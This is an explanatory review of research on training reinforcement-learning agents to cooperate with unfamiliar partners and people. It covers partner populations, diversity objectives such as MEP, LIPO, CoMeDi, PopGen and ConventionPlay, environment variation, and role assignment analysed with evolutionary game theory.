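A candidate that the first agent would beat nine times in ten had about one eighteenth of the sampling weight of an equally strong one. The program then split the four players into teams at random, so an agent's teammate in one match could be its opponent in the next. Thirty agents can form 82,215 different two-on-two matches, ignoring team colours, and training lasted about 450,000 games.

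For the slower loop, the program periodically compared each agent with another and used their Elo ratings, the skill scores used in chess, to estimate which would win. If the predicted result was lopsided enough (the paper gives a threshold of 70 per cent), the predicted loser copied the other agent's network, settings and internal rewards, which are the points an agent gives itself for events such as picking up the flag. Each copied setting and reward then had a 5 per cent chance of moving up or down by a fifth, and the agent played 1,000 games before it could change again. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping a population diverse as a limitation of their method.

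The researchers trained simpler versions of the agent to find out which parts of the method mattered. One test was "fetch", a version of the game without opponents, in which two copies of the same agent collect flags together.

| Agent | What it adds to the agent above | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, rewards set by hand | | 9 |
| PBT, rewards set by hand | Sampled partners and PBT's tuning | 14 |
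| PBT, evolved internal rewards | Rewards that PBT adjusts | 23 |
| Full agent | A network that works at two speeds | 37 |

Only the step from 9 to 14 flags involves sampling, and it also introduces PBT's tuning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of meeting different partners. The fetch test pairs each agent with a copy of itself, so it provides evidence about skill and teamwork but very little about how agents play with unfamiliar partners.

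McKee and colleagues offer a cleaner test of population size. They trained agents in a grid-world version of Capture the Flag, with random draws and no copying:

| Population size | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 751 |
| 2 | 936 |
| 4 | 1042 |
| 8 | 1123 |
| 16 | 1145 |

By the standard Elo formula, agents from the largest population would beat agents trained alone about 90% of the time. Nearly half of the gain came from adding a second agent, and going from eight agents to 16 added almost nothing. But these ratings measure how often a team wins, so they don't separate cooperation from the ability to beat opponents.

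### Playing Capture the Flag with people

Jaderberg and colleagues also ran a tournament with 40 experienced players of first-person games. They mixed people and agents at random into teams, didn't tell the players who was who, and didn't let them communicate. Teams of two people captured 16 fewer flags per game, on average, than teams of two agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and then only about 5 per cent of the time. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), a later account, adds that participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the other human players.

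These agents worked with partners they had never met, but coordination may not be why they won. They reacted to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people, and hit with 80 per cent of their shots, compared with 48. The researchers also trained agents with a 267-millisecond delay, and strong human players still won only 21 per cent of their games against them. So speed wasn't the whole explanation, but a fast and accurate teammate is useful even if it coordinates badly.

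Two professional games testers looked for weaknesses in the original agents. After six hours of practice on one fixed map, they could win consistently. They had studied and mapped the agents' usual routes, and they captured flags by avoiding the agents. When the map changed every game, they won only 25 per cent of the time, even after 12 hours of practice. The agents evidently had habits that opponents could learn, but changing the map made these hard to exploit.

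### When the whole population overfits

The main objection to co-learning populations is that they may learn conventions that other populations don't share. Random re-pairing brings all 12 agents in the corridor to the same side, but nothing in the game determines which side. A second population trained in the same way will settle on the opposite side half the time, so cross-play between two such populations averages 0.5, no better than between agents trained separately by self-play. Larger populations don't help, because their choice of side is still arbitrary.

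Averaging over partners weakens the reinforcement of a habit that earns reward with only one of them, but a habit that the whole population shares earns reward with every partner and is reinforced at full strength. For example, once every agent keeps left when passing, an agent that tries keeping right earns no reward, and no agent practices with partners who keep right.

Overfitting to a population is also harder to notice than overfitting to a fixed partner. If a researcher swaps partners among the six fixed pairs, the collisions show up immediately, unless all the pairs happened to learn the same convention. Agents that trained as one population pass this test, and their overfitting shows up only when they are paired with people or with agents from a separate population.

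*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (2024) notes that cooperative strategies can overfit to one another within a population. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) tried policy ensembles, in which each agent keeps several policies and uses one per episode, but its agents still couldn't cooperate with a new partner. *PopGen* (2026) describes cooking agents that rarely needed to fetch onions during training and then didn't fetch them when paired with new partners. An agent can therefore train with many partners and still get little or no practice at a basic part of the task.

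The 32 co-learning agents of Strouse and colleagues also seem to have shared a habit. In kitchens with two cooking pots, they strongly preferred one, while people used both almost equally. An agent that waits at its preferred pot does not help a person who is filling the other.

The corridor exaggerates the problem because agents that have agreed on a side have nothing left to differ about. In Overcooked, McKee and colleagues found that agents from larger co-learning populations earned significantly more in cross-play than agents trained alone, and again most of the gain came from adding a second agent. Agents that share a general plan for cooking can still vary in their timing and routes. Training with that variation probably helps an agent handle small differences in a partner's behavior, even if it doesn't prepare the agent for a partner with a different plan.

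### Overcooked with human partners

Carroll and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that self-play's success in competitive games would carry over to cooperation. An agent that plans for best play can only benefit from an opponent's mistake, but a teammate's mistake hurts it. In one of their small examples, an agent aims for a joint reward of 8, but its partner makes the wrong move and both end up with 1.

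In their version of Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, and then plate and deliver the soup for 20 points. They used five kitchen layouts and trained separate agents for each. The PBT population had three members. In each round of training, all possible pairs played, and then a mutated copy of the best agent replaced the worst.

For comparison, they trained a "human-aware" agent using a model of human play. They recorded about 16 games between people in each layout, split the recordings in half, and trained a network on each half to imitate the players. One imitator was the agent's training partner, and the other stood in for a human in the tests.

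With this stand-in, the self-play and PBT agents did worse than the human-aware agent and often struggled to match even a plain imitator of human play. The stand-in is a limited test, however, because models of this kind don't cover the full range of what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found this by comparing such models with human players.

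Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than the self-play and PBT agents in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Across all layouts, its advantage was significant over both self-play (p = 0.01) and PBT (p < 0.01).

That analysis left out 41 episodes because many participants had spent their time watching the agent or getting in its way. With those episodes included, the advantage over PBT, which matters most here, remained significant, while the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The overall difference between agent types was also weaker. The paper gives p < 0.01 for it, but the reported F statistic of 4.10 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02.

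The researchers' descriptions of play suggest that self-play and PBT agents had trouble with people because they stuck to fixed habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually acted as if both cooks would move clockwise, or both anticlockwise, during a given part of the task. People had no such preference and collided with the agent until they gave way to it. In a cramped kitchen, the agents kept trying to take one of two equally good routes to the serving counter even when a person was standing in it. Some people worked out these habits and played around them, which may be why the differences were smaller with real people than with the stand-in.

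The study is a rather harsh test of partner sampling because each PBT agent had only two others to meet, and after a single replacement two of the three shared a policy. Strouse and colleagues used a population more than ten times as large, with no copying. In their test with 114 people, agents from this population and an agent trained with a model of human play did not differ significantly in the number of soups delivered, although the latter outscored self-play. Participants still preferred the agent trained with the human model (p = 0.003). These results suggest that a larger co-learning population narrows the gap, although the two studies used different learning algorithms and networks. In Strouse and colleagues' experiment, an agent trained with frozen, more varied partners beat all the others.

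Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. The imitator behaves more randomly than a trained agent, so an agent that trains with it encounters more situations, and this may matter more than the imitator's resemblance to people. They thought this unlikely, but proposed training one agent on many different kitchens to see whether self-play would then be enough.

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trained a single policy in self-play across a large range of layouts, and concluded that varying the environment may be much more effective than varying the partners. The benefit of adding layouts probably has a limit. When McKee and colleagues varied the number of Overcooked layouts used in training, agents that had trained on more layouts did better in new ones. In the layouts they had trained on, however, pairs did best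 after training on 100 or 1,000 layouts, and worse after 10,000.

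## Making the training partners differ from one another

Agents that keep learning while they play one another tend to settle on one convention, and then none of them gets any practice with a different one. Researchers usually get round this by training in two stages. They first build a population of partners that follow different conventions, and freeze it. Then they train one new agent, the cooperator, with partners drawn at random from the frozen population. With partners π₁ to π_K, the cooperator learns to raise

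J(π) = 1/K · Σ R(π, πₖ),

where R(π, πₖ) is the return that the two earn together. A policy that makes this average as high as possible is a best response to the population.

What a cooperator learns depends heavily on which partners are in its training pool. In the ten-meeting passing game, a cooperator that trains with both left-keepers and right-keepers does best by copying its partner's last move. If all the partners kept left, a cooperator could earn the full 10 by always keeping left, without learning to adapt.

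### Fictitious Co-Play

Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), introduced by Strouse and colleagues in 2021, is the usual baseline to beat in later papers. It trains 32 self-play agents that differ only in their starting weights and keeps three frozen copies of each (untrained, half-trained and fully trained). In each episode, the cooperator plays with one of these 96 partners, chosen at random.

The different starting weights lead to partners with different conventions. One run may produce cooks that circle the kitchen clockwise, and another may produce cooks that circle it anticlockwise. The early copies add partners with low skill. An untrained network wanders about and gets in the way, so a cooperator paired with it has to walk round it and make the soup alone. A half-trained network does some of the work, but not reliably. Both give the cooperator practice with partners that don't do their share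 on time, though neither realistically imitates a human beginner. They require no extra training, because the self-play runs produce them anyway.

The early copies turned out to matter a lot. Strouse and colleagues counted the soups delivered per episode with three kinds of unfamiliar partner:

| What varies in the pool | Imitator of human play | Mixed self-play agents | Untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
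| Starting weights and skill (FCP) | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Starting weights only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Starting weights and network design | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| All three | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

The 32 fully trained partners already contain whatever conventions the different starting weights produce. When trained with those partners alone, the cooperator delivered fewer than half as many soups with the imitator as it did when trained with the full pool. FCP has a slight advantage in the other two columns because the untrained test agents resemble a third of its training pool, and 40 of the 60 mixed self-play agents were also untrained or half-trained. The imitator column doesn't have this problem.

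In the study with 114 people, each participant played 20 one-minute episodes across five kitchens. Teams with an FCP agent delivered more soups than teams with any other agent (p < 0.001 in each comparison), and the agent again did significantly worse when trained without the early copies. Participants also preferred the FCP agent to every other agent, though the preference over the one trained with a model of human play was only just significant (p = 0.047). People often stood still, which self-play partners rarely do. The FCP agent moved more than the other agents in four of the five kitchens, probably because it got stuck behind people less often. One participant said that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me".

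### Why independent runs may not differ enough

Nothing in FCP makes one self-play run differ from the next. If a game has K equally likely conventions and a researcher trains N partners independently, any given convention is missing from the pool with probability (1 − 1/K)^N.

*PopGen* tests self-play agents in a rendezvous game, where two players score only if they meet at the same one of four landmarks. In five pools of four agents, the agents in each pool had an average of 2.8 different favourite landmarks between them, and in one pool all four agents went west. Four independent draws from four equally likely landmarks would cover 2.7 on average, so chance is enough to explain this result, which the paper treats as a collapse of self-play onto a few conventions.

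Training more partners helps, but slowly. It takes 16 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of including all four landmarks. It takes 59 runs to have the same chance of including a convention that self-play finds only once in 20 runs, and people may like that convention. Several methods therefore change the partners' rewards to encourage differences between them.

### Rewarding unusual actions

*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (MEP) trains each partner in self-play with the reward

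r(s, a) − α log π̄(a | s).

Here r is the ordinary task reward, π̄(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s averaged over the population, and α scales the bonus. Actions that are rarer in the population get a larger bonus. If a pool for the passing game holds two partners that both keep left, π̄(left) is 1 and the bonus is zero. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, each action has an average probability of 1/2, and both partners get a bonus of α log 2, or about 0.69α.

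Two partners that each flip a coin would collect the same bonus as two that always make opposite choices, because the average policy is the same. *PopGen* explains that the entropy of the average policy is the sum of how random each partner is on its own and how much the partners disagree. In the passing game, coin-flippers earn less task reward because they collide half the time. But where randomness doesn't lower the task reward, as with two equally short routes to the onions, a partner can earn the bonus by choosing a route at random, without following any new convention.

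A large enough bonus raises the population's entropy. In the five standard kitchens, entropy ranged from 0.88 to 1.12 without the bonus and from 1.12 to 1.79 with α = 0.04, although some smaller values of α lowered entropy.

MEP also pairs the cooperator more often with difficult partners. A cooperator can raise its unweighted average score across partners by improving with easy ones and neglecting difficult ones. MEP therefore ranks the partners from easiest (1) to hardest (K) and draws each with probability proportional to its rank raised to a power β. With four partners and β = 1, the cooperator plays with the easiest in 10 per cent of episodes and the hardest in 40 per cent.

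Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, object to any measure of difference based on actions. They describe two teams of cooks that divide the work identically but walk different routes. The teams' actions differ considerably, yet a cook could switch teams without either team making fewer soups.

### Incompatible partners, and sabotage

The swap suggests a better test: two partners differ if they do badly together. A method called LIPO trains on this directly. Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, give its objective for a partner π as, in essence,

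R(π, π) − λ · max R(π, πₖ),

where the maximum runs over the other partners in the pool and λ is a positive weight. A partner should do well with its own copy and badly with even the most compatible of the others. If the passing-game pool already has a left-keeper, another left-keeper scores 1 − λ and a right-keeper scores 1. A cook that merely takes another route gains nothing, because it still works well with the existing cooks.

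Sarkar and colleagues also derive this kind of objective from what the pool is for. Let S be the average score when each test partner plays with the most compatible member of the pool. Adding a new partner π raises S by at least

p(π) · [R(π, π) − max R(π, πₖ)],

where p(π) is the probability that a test partner plays like π. With λ = 1, the bracket is the LIPO objective. Training leaves out p(π), which nobody knows, so a partner can score highly by being different in a way that no real partner would ever be.

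The easiest way to do that is sabotage. Suppose the pool for the ten-meeting passing game already has one agent that always keeps left and another that always keeps right, so no simple conventions remain to be found. A third agent goes left at the first meeting and right at the second. If its partner has made the same two moves, it keeps left from then on. Otherwise, it always takes the side opposite to its partner's last move.

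| Third agent | With its own copy | With the left-keeper | With the right-keeper | LIPO objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps left | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 − 10λ |
| Sabotages strangers | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 − λ |

The saboteur wins for every positive λ, although it adds no useful way to pass anyone. Sarkar and colleagues call its opening moves a handshake. In their Overcooked example, a cook leaves a plate in an odd place. If its partner soon picks up the plate, the two make soup as usual. Otherwise, the cook starts to ruin the game. At best, a cooperator trained with this cook learns the handshake, which no human player will perform.

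Their remedy, a method called CoMeDi, adds a third term:

R(π, π) + λ_M · M(π) − λ_X · max R(π, πₖ).

M(π) is the return from mixed play. Each mixed-play episode begins with moves drawn from both self-play and cross-play, then switches to self-play without warning at a random moment, and only rewards after the switch count. An agent whose handshake fails may therefore be about to play with its own copy, in which case sabotage would lower its score. It can still do badly in cross-play without sabotage, for instance by expecting onions from the left when its partner brings them from the right. In a user study in Overcooked, an agent trained with these partners scored higher than agents trained by self-play or by a method that rewards differences in actions, and it surpassed human-level performance.

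CoMeDi needs a lot of data because each new partner has to practise with itself (self-play), with all the earlier partners (cross-play), and in mixed play. Loo and colleagues need less because they train partners inside a learned model of the game. Self-play can then start from situations that arose in cross-play, which discourages sabotage without separate mixed-play episodes. In their experiments, the real play needed grew only in proportion to the number of partners.

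Partners can also be incompatible with one another without covering all the conventions. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) gives an example in which two players have to reach the same corner of a grid. A pool of four partners, one for each corner, scores 36 − 48α under LIPO, where α is the weight on cross-play. A pool of four partners split evenly between two corners scores 40 − 40α, which is higher for every positive α. A cooperator trained on the second pool would have no practice with partners who head for the other two corners.

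### Hidden rewards

Another way to vary the partners is to give them different rewards. According to Loo and colleagues, *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* adds a secret reward to each partner's task reward. This secret reward depends on game events, such as handling plates, with weights drawn at random for each partner. The method trains a best response alongside each biased partner and puts both in the pool. A partner rewarded for handling plates and penalized for handling onions will divide the work differently from one with other weights, and it has no incentive to sabotage unfamiliar partners.

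Sarkar and colleagues point out that somebody has to choose the events to reward, which may be impractical in a complicated game. The reward may also fail to produce the intended behaviour. *PopGen* compares two ways of turning the same written descriptions into partners. In one, a language model writes a reward and a network is trained on it. In the other, the language model writes the partner's program. A second model judged from the partners' play that the trained networks behaved as described in 43 per cent of episodes and the programs in 66 per cent.

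### Partners written by a language model

The full *PopGen* method, published in October 2026, uses those programs. A language model proposes many styles of play for a game, such as a cook who specialises in loading the pot, then selects the best and writes each as a short Python program. A vision-language model watches the program play and judges whether it matches the description. If it doesn't, another model suggests corrections until the program matches or the attempts run out. The finished programs become the frozen pool, and the cooperator trains with them, favouring difficult partners as in MEP.

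The researchers tested cooperators in four games, with four hand-written partners in each that the language models had never seen. These are the average team rewards over five runs:

| Game | Self-play pool | FCP | MEP | CoMeDi | PopGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendezvous | 1.01 | 0.93 | 1.45 | 1.56 | 1.70 |
| Food gathering | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Predator and prey | 1.21 | 1.27 | 1.30 | 1.02 | 1.59 |
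| Overcooked | 63 | 41 | 34 | 86 | 121 |

PopGen did best with 14 of the 16 test partners. With the two cooks in Overcooked that only serve soup, CoMeDi scored 141 and 112, while PopGen scored 53 with each. PopGen's overall lead in Overcooked is uncertain because its results varied widely between runs.

The Overcooked comparison also puts the older methods at a disadvantage. The FCP pool came from four self-play runs instead of the original 32, and the cooperators trained for 4 million frames, while the original agents trained for a billion steps. The self-play partners were hardly competent. This version of the game rewards each subtask, and serving soup made up 0 per cent, after rounding, of the subtasks that all 20 self-play policies carried out when paired with copies of themselves. For a team that served everything it cooked, the figure would be about 10 per cent. The test partners are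 short programs that each follow one clear pattern of behaviour, much like PopGen's training partners. No people took part, so it isn't known whether the advantage would carry over to human partners.

### Partners that can adapt too

All these pools contain partners that stick to one way of playing, so the cooperator learns to follow its partner's convention. Following can be a poor choice when some conventions are better than others and the partner would switch. It can also fail completely, as with the two agents in the corridor that copy each other and swap sides forever.

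Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, put adaptable partners in the pool. They build it in layers:

1. Train a population in self-play, let every pair play together, and group the agents that get similar results with the same partners. Each group counts as a convention.
2. Train a set of followers. Each one practises with some of the conventions but never with all of them, so it can adapt only within its own repertoire.
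3. Train the cooperator with both the fixed partners and the followers.

The cooperator can't tell at first which kind of partner it has. It does best to try a valuable convention, wait to see whether the partner follows, and adopt the partner's convention if it doesn't. The ConventionPlay agent did this in a 20-round matching game. When the partner was committed to the worst convention, most other agents adopted that convention within one to three rounds, while the ConventionPlay agent held out for three to six.

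They tested this in the matching game, a rendezvous game with six landmarks, and Task-Relay, in which two agents build an object with a series of tools. The scores below are normalised returns from the versions in which every convention has a different value.

| Game | Test partners | FCP | CoMeDi | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Fixed | 37.4 | 29.0 | 36.6 |
| Matching | Adaptable | 24.0 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
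| Rendezvous | Fixed | 56.5 | 16.6 | 60.6 |
| Rendezvous | Adaptable | 53.7 | 21.0 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay | Fixed | 38.9 | 16.8 | 44.7 |
| Task-Relay | Adaptable | 14.5 | 8.9 | 53.7 |

Trying out conventions wastes time when the partner can't change. Sriraman and colleagues put the loss at 0 to 5 per cent, but it was larger in a version of Task-Relay where only some conventions differ in value. In that version, ConventionPlay scored 74.3 with fixed partners, while the best alternative scored 81.3.

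Two followers can also do badly together in Task-Relay. When all its conventions were equally good, cooperators trained on MEP and LIPO pools scored 79 and 74 with fixed partners, but only 18 and 8 with adaptable ones, because each agent kept making non-committal moves while it waited for the other to choose. The adaptable test partners in these comparisons were made the same way as ConventionPlay's training partners, which favors ConventionPlay, but the researchers found a similar pattern with hand-coded partners.

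### Population size and population diversity

Population size is the number of partners in the pool. Population diversity is how much they differ in ways that matter to a teammate, and a pool can have plenty of one and little of the other. An earlier workshop version of the ConventionPlay paper gives a way to count conventions. Sriraman and colleagues place two policies in the same convention if, when paired, they earn nearly as much as the weaker of them earns with its own copy. If the pairing costs more than some larger margin, the policies belong to different conventions. By this count, a hundred left-keepers have a size of 100 and a diversity of one. (The count leaves out differences in skill, which mattered so much in FCP.)

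Three experiments help to separate the effect of the number of partners from the effect of their variety. In Overcooked, *PopGen* always used eight partners but varied how many distinct behaviours they had, filling the remaining places with copies. With one or two behaviours, every cooperator failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the average score with the most difficult partner rose, to as much as 39. The average score over all partners rose by 34 per cent with a fourth behaviour and then levelled off. The size of the pool can't explain these differences because it never changed.

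Hui and colleagues' 2025 method rewards training partners for choosing different actions from one another. When they turned that reward off in the card game Hanabi, the partners soon all chose the same action in the same situation, and the cooperator did worse with partners it hadn't trained with, even though its training scores looked good. Setting the reward too high didn't make the partners any more varied, and it made them worse players.

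In the FCP experiments, one cooperator trained with only 12 partners, drawn from four self-play runs at three skill levels each. It delivered 8.4 soups with the human imitator, compared with 4.7 for a cooperator trained with 32 experts.

Size still predicts performance with strangers up to a point, because more partners usually bring more variety. Strouse and colleagues varied the number of self-play runs, keeping three skill levels for each:

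| Self-play runs | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soups with the human imitator | 8.4 | 9.1 | 10.2 | 10.6 | 10.4 | 10.8 |

The curve is nearly flat after 32, which is roughly what random draws would produce. If a game had ten equally likely conventions, four runs would produce 3.4 of them on average, 16 runs would produce 8.1, and 32 runs 9.7, leaving almost nothing for further runs to add. PopGen levels off at four behaviours, perhaps because its language model picks partners to be different rather than relying on chance. So there is no reason to expect one population size to be right for every game or method.

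Hui and colleagues describe their method as "population-size-free", but what it really does is make large populations cheap. All the partners share one network, and each has only a small output section of its own. On hardware that could hold a single MEP agent for five-player Hanabi, they could train a population of eight. Somebody still has to choose the number, and it still matters. They paired cooperators with 40 agents from ordinary self-play methods and got these scores:

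| Population size | 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEP, with the shared network | 7.08 | 8.84 | 10.48 | 8.25 |
| Hui and colleagues' method | 6.18 | 11.35 | 11.39 | 9.10 |

Both did worse with 15 partners than with eight, as did a third method in the comparison. With only four runs per setting, the drop could be partly noise. It could also be that the cooperators got less practice with each partner, since the length of training stayed the same.

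The benefit of a larger pool also depends on how well the cooperator can use it. In one difficult kitchen, Ni and colleagues trained agents on pools of 5 to 75 partners, built with random rewards, and tested them with 25 other partners. A single cooperator improved as the pool grew, but a set of specialists, with one chosen to suit each partner, improved more.

The proportion of partners following each convention also matters. If nine partners out of ten keep left, a cooperator gains little from learning to handle the tenth. Sriraman and colleagues corrected an unbalanced pool by first drawing a convention at random and then a partner that follows it. This raised the normalised return by up to 40 per cent in a test where every convention was equally common. The correction would help less if real partners mostly followed the common convention.

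### Varying the kitchen instead

Some researchers think the variety should come from the environment. An agent that always trains in one kitchen can learn a fixed routine that fits its partner's fixed routine. If the kitchen changes every episode, no single routine works, and the agent has to learn more general habits, such as fetching whatever is missing and keeping out of the way. Agents from separate runs are more likely to share habits like these. Jha and colleagues argued this in their 2025 study of cross-environment cooperation, and their self-play agent also worked well with people.

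In Overcooked experiments, McKee and colleagues (2022) found that training on more layouts helped agents in new kitchens, and training in larger populations helped them play with new partners.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, from November 2026, tests varied partners and varied environments together. In its simplest game, two agents score by standing on the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play or FCP with the goals in fixed places failed when the goals moved. Agents trained by self-play with the goals in many places coped with new positions but did worse with a new partner. When both the positions and the partner were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with varied positions and partners. Moving the goals doesn't determine which one to stand on, so separate runs can still form different conventions.

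The combined method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, follows the FCP recipe but draws a new kitchen as well as a new partner for each episode. It had the best average cross-play score in the five standard kitchens, even though, unlike the single-kitchen methods, it had never trained in them. Seventy-three people then played with six kinds of agent in two of those kitchens. The combined method scored significantly higher than each of the others, including FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and the agent trained only on varied kitchens. Participants also rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating.

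Jha and colleagues had tried the same combination with standard networks and got poor results. The 2026 cooperator is also trained to predict the next state of the game, and to do that well it has to anticipate what its partner will do. Without this task, its cross-play scores were clearly lower. Its advantage over training on varied kitchens alone may therefore come partly from the prediction task and not only from the varied partners.

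## Assigning roles at random

Random role assignment means drawing afresh in each episode which agent takes which role. If a game has n roles and every arrangement is equally likely, an agent spends 1/n of its episodes in each. In the narrow passage (2 for going, 1 for yielding, 0 each if both do the same), an agent with random roles learns to raise

J(π) = ½ · R_E(π) + ½ · R_W(π),

where R_E and R_W are its expected returns at the east and west ends.

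Shuffling the roles has three separate effects. One is that every agent learns to play both ends, just as every agent in a signalling game would learn both to speak and to listen. Without shuffling, an agent that has always been East may learn only to go, and if a researcher moves it to the west end, it will probably still go and collide with the new East.

Random assignment also means that a role no longer identifies its holder. If A and B always play East and C and D always play West, an agent playing East always faces C or D. Once roles are shuffled, it could face any of the other agents, so it needs a cue other than role to treat one of them differently from the rest.

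Random roles also even out the gains from a favourable position. If East always goes, every agent's average approaches 1.5 over many episodes. After 100 episodes, the average still varies slightly by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Strict alternation would bring the average to exactly 1.5 after every second episode.

Assigning roles at random evens out the agents' scores but doesn't change their incentives. An agent that can see which end it is at can behave differently at each, so training can improve R_E and R_W separately. An agent at the west end yields because the other player is going and it would get 0 instead of 1 if it went too, not because it will get a turn as East later.

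### Solving the narrow passage

If the players can see which end they are at, they can follow the convention "East goes, West yields". This is an equilibrium, since East would drop from 2 points to 0 by yielding and West would drop from 1 to 0 by going. The opposite convention is also an equilibrium, and under either one the players' scores total 3 points per episode. Each player averages 1.5 if roles are random, but if roles are permanent, one gets 2 in every episode and the other gets 1. Further training won't close this gap, because the worse-off agent can't gain by changing its behaviour alone.

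Now suppose that the players come from one population and see nothing that distinguishes them. Let p be the probability that a player goes. Going earns 2(1 − p) on average, and yielding earns p. If going earned more, training would raise p, and if yielding earned more, training would lower it. The two are equal when

2(1 − p) = p, so p = 2/3,

and each player then expects 2/3 of a point. Both go with probability 4/9 and both yield with probability 1/9, so they waste five episodes in nine. A large population can reach the same result without any agent randomising, if two thirds of the agents always go and the rest always yield.

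The symmetric equilibrium gives each player less than half of what rotating roles give, and less even than the 1 point that a permanent West gets. *The evolution of taking roles* (Herold and Kuzmics, 2016) shows that, in games of this kind, the player in the worse role does better than in the symmetric equilibrium exactly when a player who yields is better off if the other goes than if both yield. This condition holds in the narrow passage, where both players get nothing if both yield. In a contest over food that two timid animals can share, a permanent loser might do better without roles.

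Herold and Kuzmics also ask what happens when players choose their own labels. Suppose that players in the passage may call themselves senior or junior, and that seniors go first. Two players with the same label play the symmetric equilibrium and get 2/3 each. If t is the proportion of seniors, a senior earns (2/3)t + 2(1 − t) on average and a junior earns t + (2/3)(1 − t). These are equal when four fifths of the population are seniors, and everyone then earns about 0.93. Too many players claim the better label, so seniors often meet each other. A schedule avoids this by always assigning the two players different roles.

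### By person, by pair or by role

A convention for the passage can be tied to the role (East goes), to the agent (A goes, at either end and against any partner) or to the pair (A goes when it meets B but yields to C). The table shows which conventions are stable when agents have separate networks and can see their own role but can't recognise a sampled partner.

| | Fixed roles | Random roles |
|---|---|---|
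| Fixed partners | "A goes" and "East goes" describe the same behaviour. One agent always gets 2 and the other 1. | By role (1.5 each) or by person (2 and 1). Each pair settles on its own. |
| Sampled partners | By role. All the agents at one end get 2 and all those at the other get 1. | By role. Every agent averages 1.5. |

With a fixed partner, random roles don't guarantee equal returns. Agents A and B face two situations, one with A at the east end and one with B there. Either agent could go in each situation, so there are four possible conventions: East goes, West goes, A goes and B goes. If the agents settle the two situations independently, one agent will always go in half of all pairs, and neither agent in those pairs needs to look at its role. This can't happen in self-play, because the same network controls both the agent that goes and the one that yields.

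With sampled partners and fixed roles, a convention based on who each agent is does not last. Suppose C always goes and D always yields at the west end. A and B, at the east end, don't know whether they have met C or D, so each earns 1 on average by going and 0.5 by yielding. Both therefore learn to go, and C then does better by yielding. The group ends up with a convention based on role, and the agents at one end keep the advantage permanently.

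If agents can recognise one another, each pair can form its own convention even when partners are sampled. Four agents form six pairs, and each pair meets in two arrangements, so there are 12 choices of which agent goes and 2¹² = 4,096 possible sets of conventions. Recognition can also let agents escape the low returns of the symmetric equilibrium when they have no visible roles.

Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, demonstrated this with the game of Chicken, which has the same two unequal equilibria as the narrow passage. They divided a population into random pairs in each episode and showed each agent only its opponent's identity. An agent dominates another if it plays the aggressive action clearly more often when the two meet. All 300 runs produced a dominance hierarchy, and most populations developed one that no other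 population had. Six agents form 15 pairs, which allows 32,768 possible hierarchies, so choosing the dominant agent in each pair at random would also have made nearly all 300 different.

In the narrow passage, four agents in a strict ranking would earn 2, 1.67, 1.33 and 1 from top to bottom. The average is 1.5, the same as under a role convention, but the inequality remains no matter how often partners change. Some hierarchies in the experiment were not strict rankings. If A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A, all three can do equally well.

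Rachum and colleagues also moved some trained agents into a new population of untrained ones, and the untrained agents learned the same hierarchy from them. A convention based on individual identity can therefore outlast the group that formed it. These agents could see identities but no roles, so the experiment doesn't show which cue agents would use if they could see both.

### One population or two

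Biologists studied the same problem in animals that fight over territory or food. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976), a strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once the whole population has adopted it, no mutant strategy can do better. The paper concludes that in symmetric contests the stable strategy is likely to be mixed, such as going with probability 2/3. But real contests often have roles, such as the owner of a territory and an intruder.

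Reinhard Selten proved in 1980 that if two opponents always have different roles, an evolutionarily stable strategy must be pure, meaning that it never randomises. The proof appears in *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (reprinted 1988). A strategy here is conditional on the role, such as "go when East, yield when West". A lecture note from the University of Helsinki, *Asymmetric games (bimatrix games)*, gives a short argument, which runs as follows for the passage:

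1. Suppose that a stable strategy randomises at the east end.
2. Going and yielding must then earn the same there, or the population would drop the worse one.
3. A mutant that always goes when East, and is otherwise unchanged, therefore earns exactly as much as everyone else.
4. Nothing keeps such mutants out, so the original strategy was not stable.

Without roles, the argument fails at the last step. Mutants that always go perform as well as the others while they are rare, but they collide when they meet one another. With roles, an agent at the east end meets only agents at the west end, where these mutants behave normally.

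The dynamics show how a population gets from random behaviour to a convention. Let x be the share of agents that go when East and y the share that go when West. In the replicator equations, a standard model of evolution and imitation, an action spreads in proportion to its advantage:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y),
dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2 − 3x).

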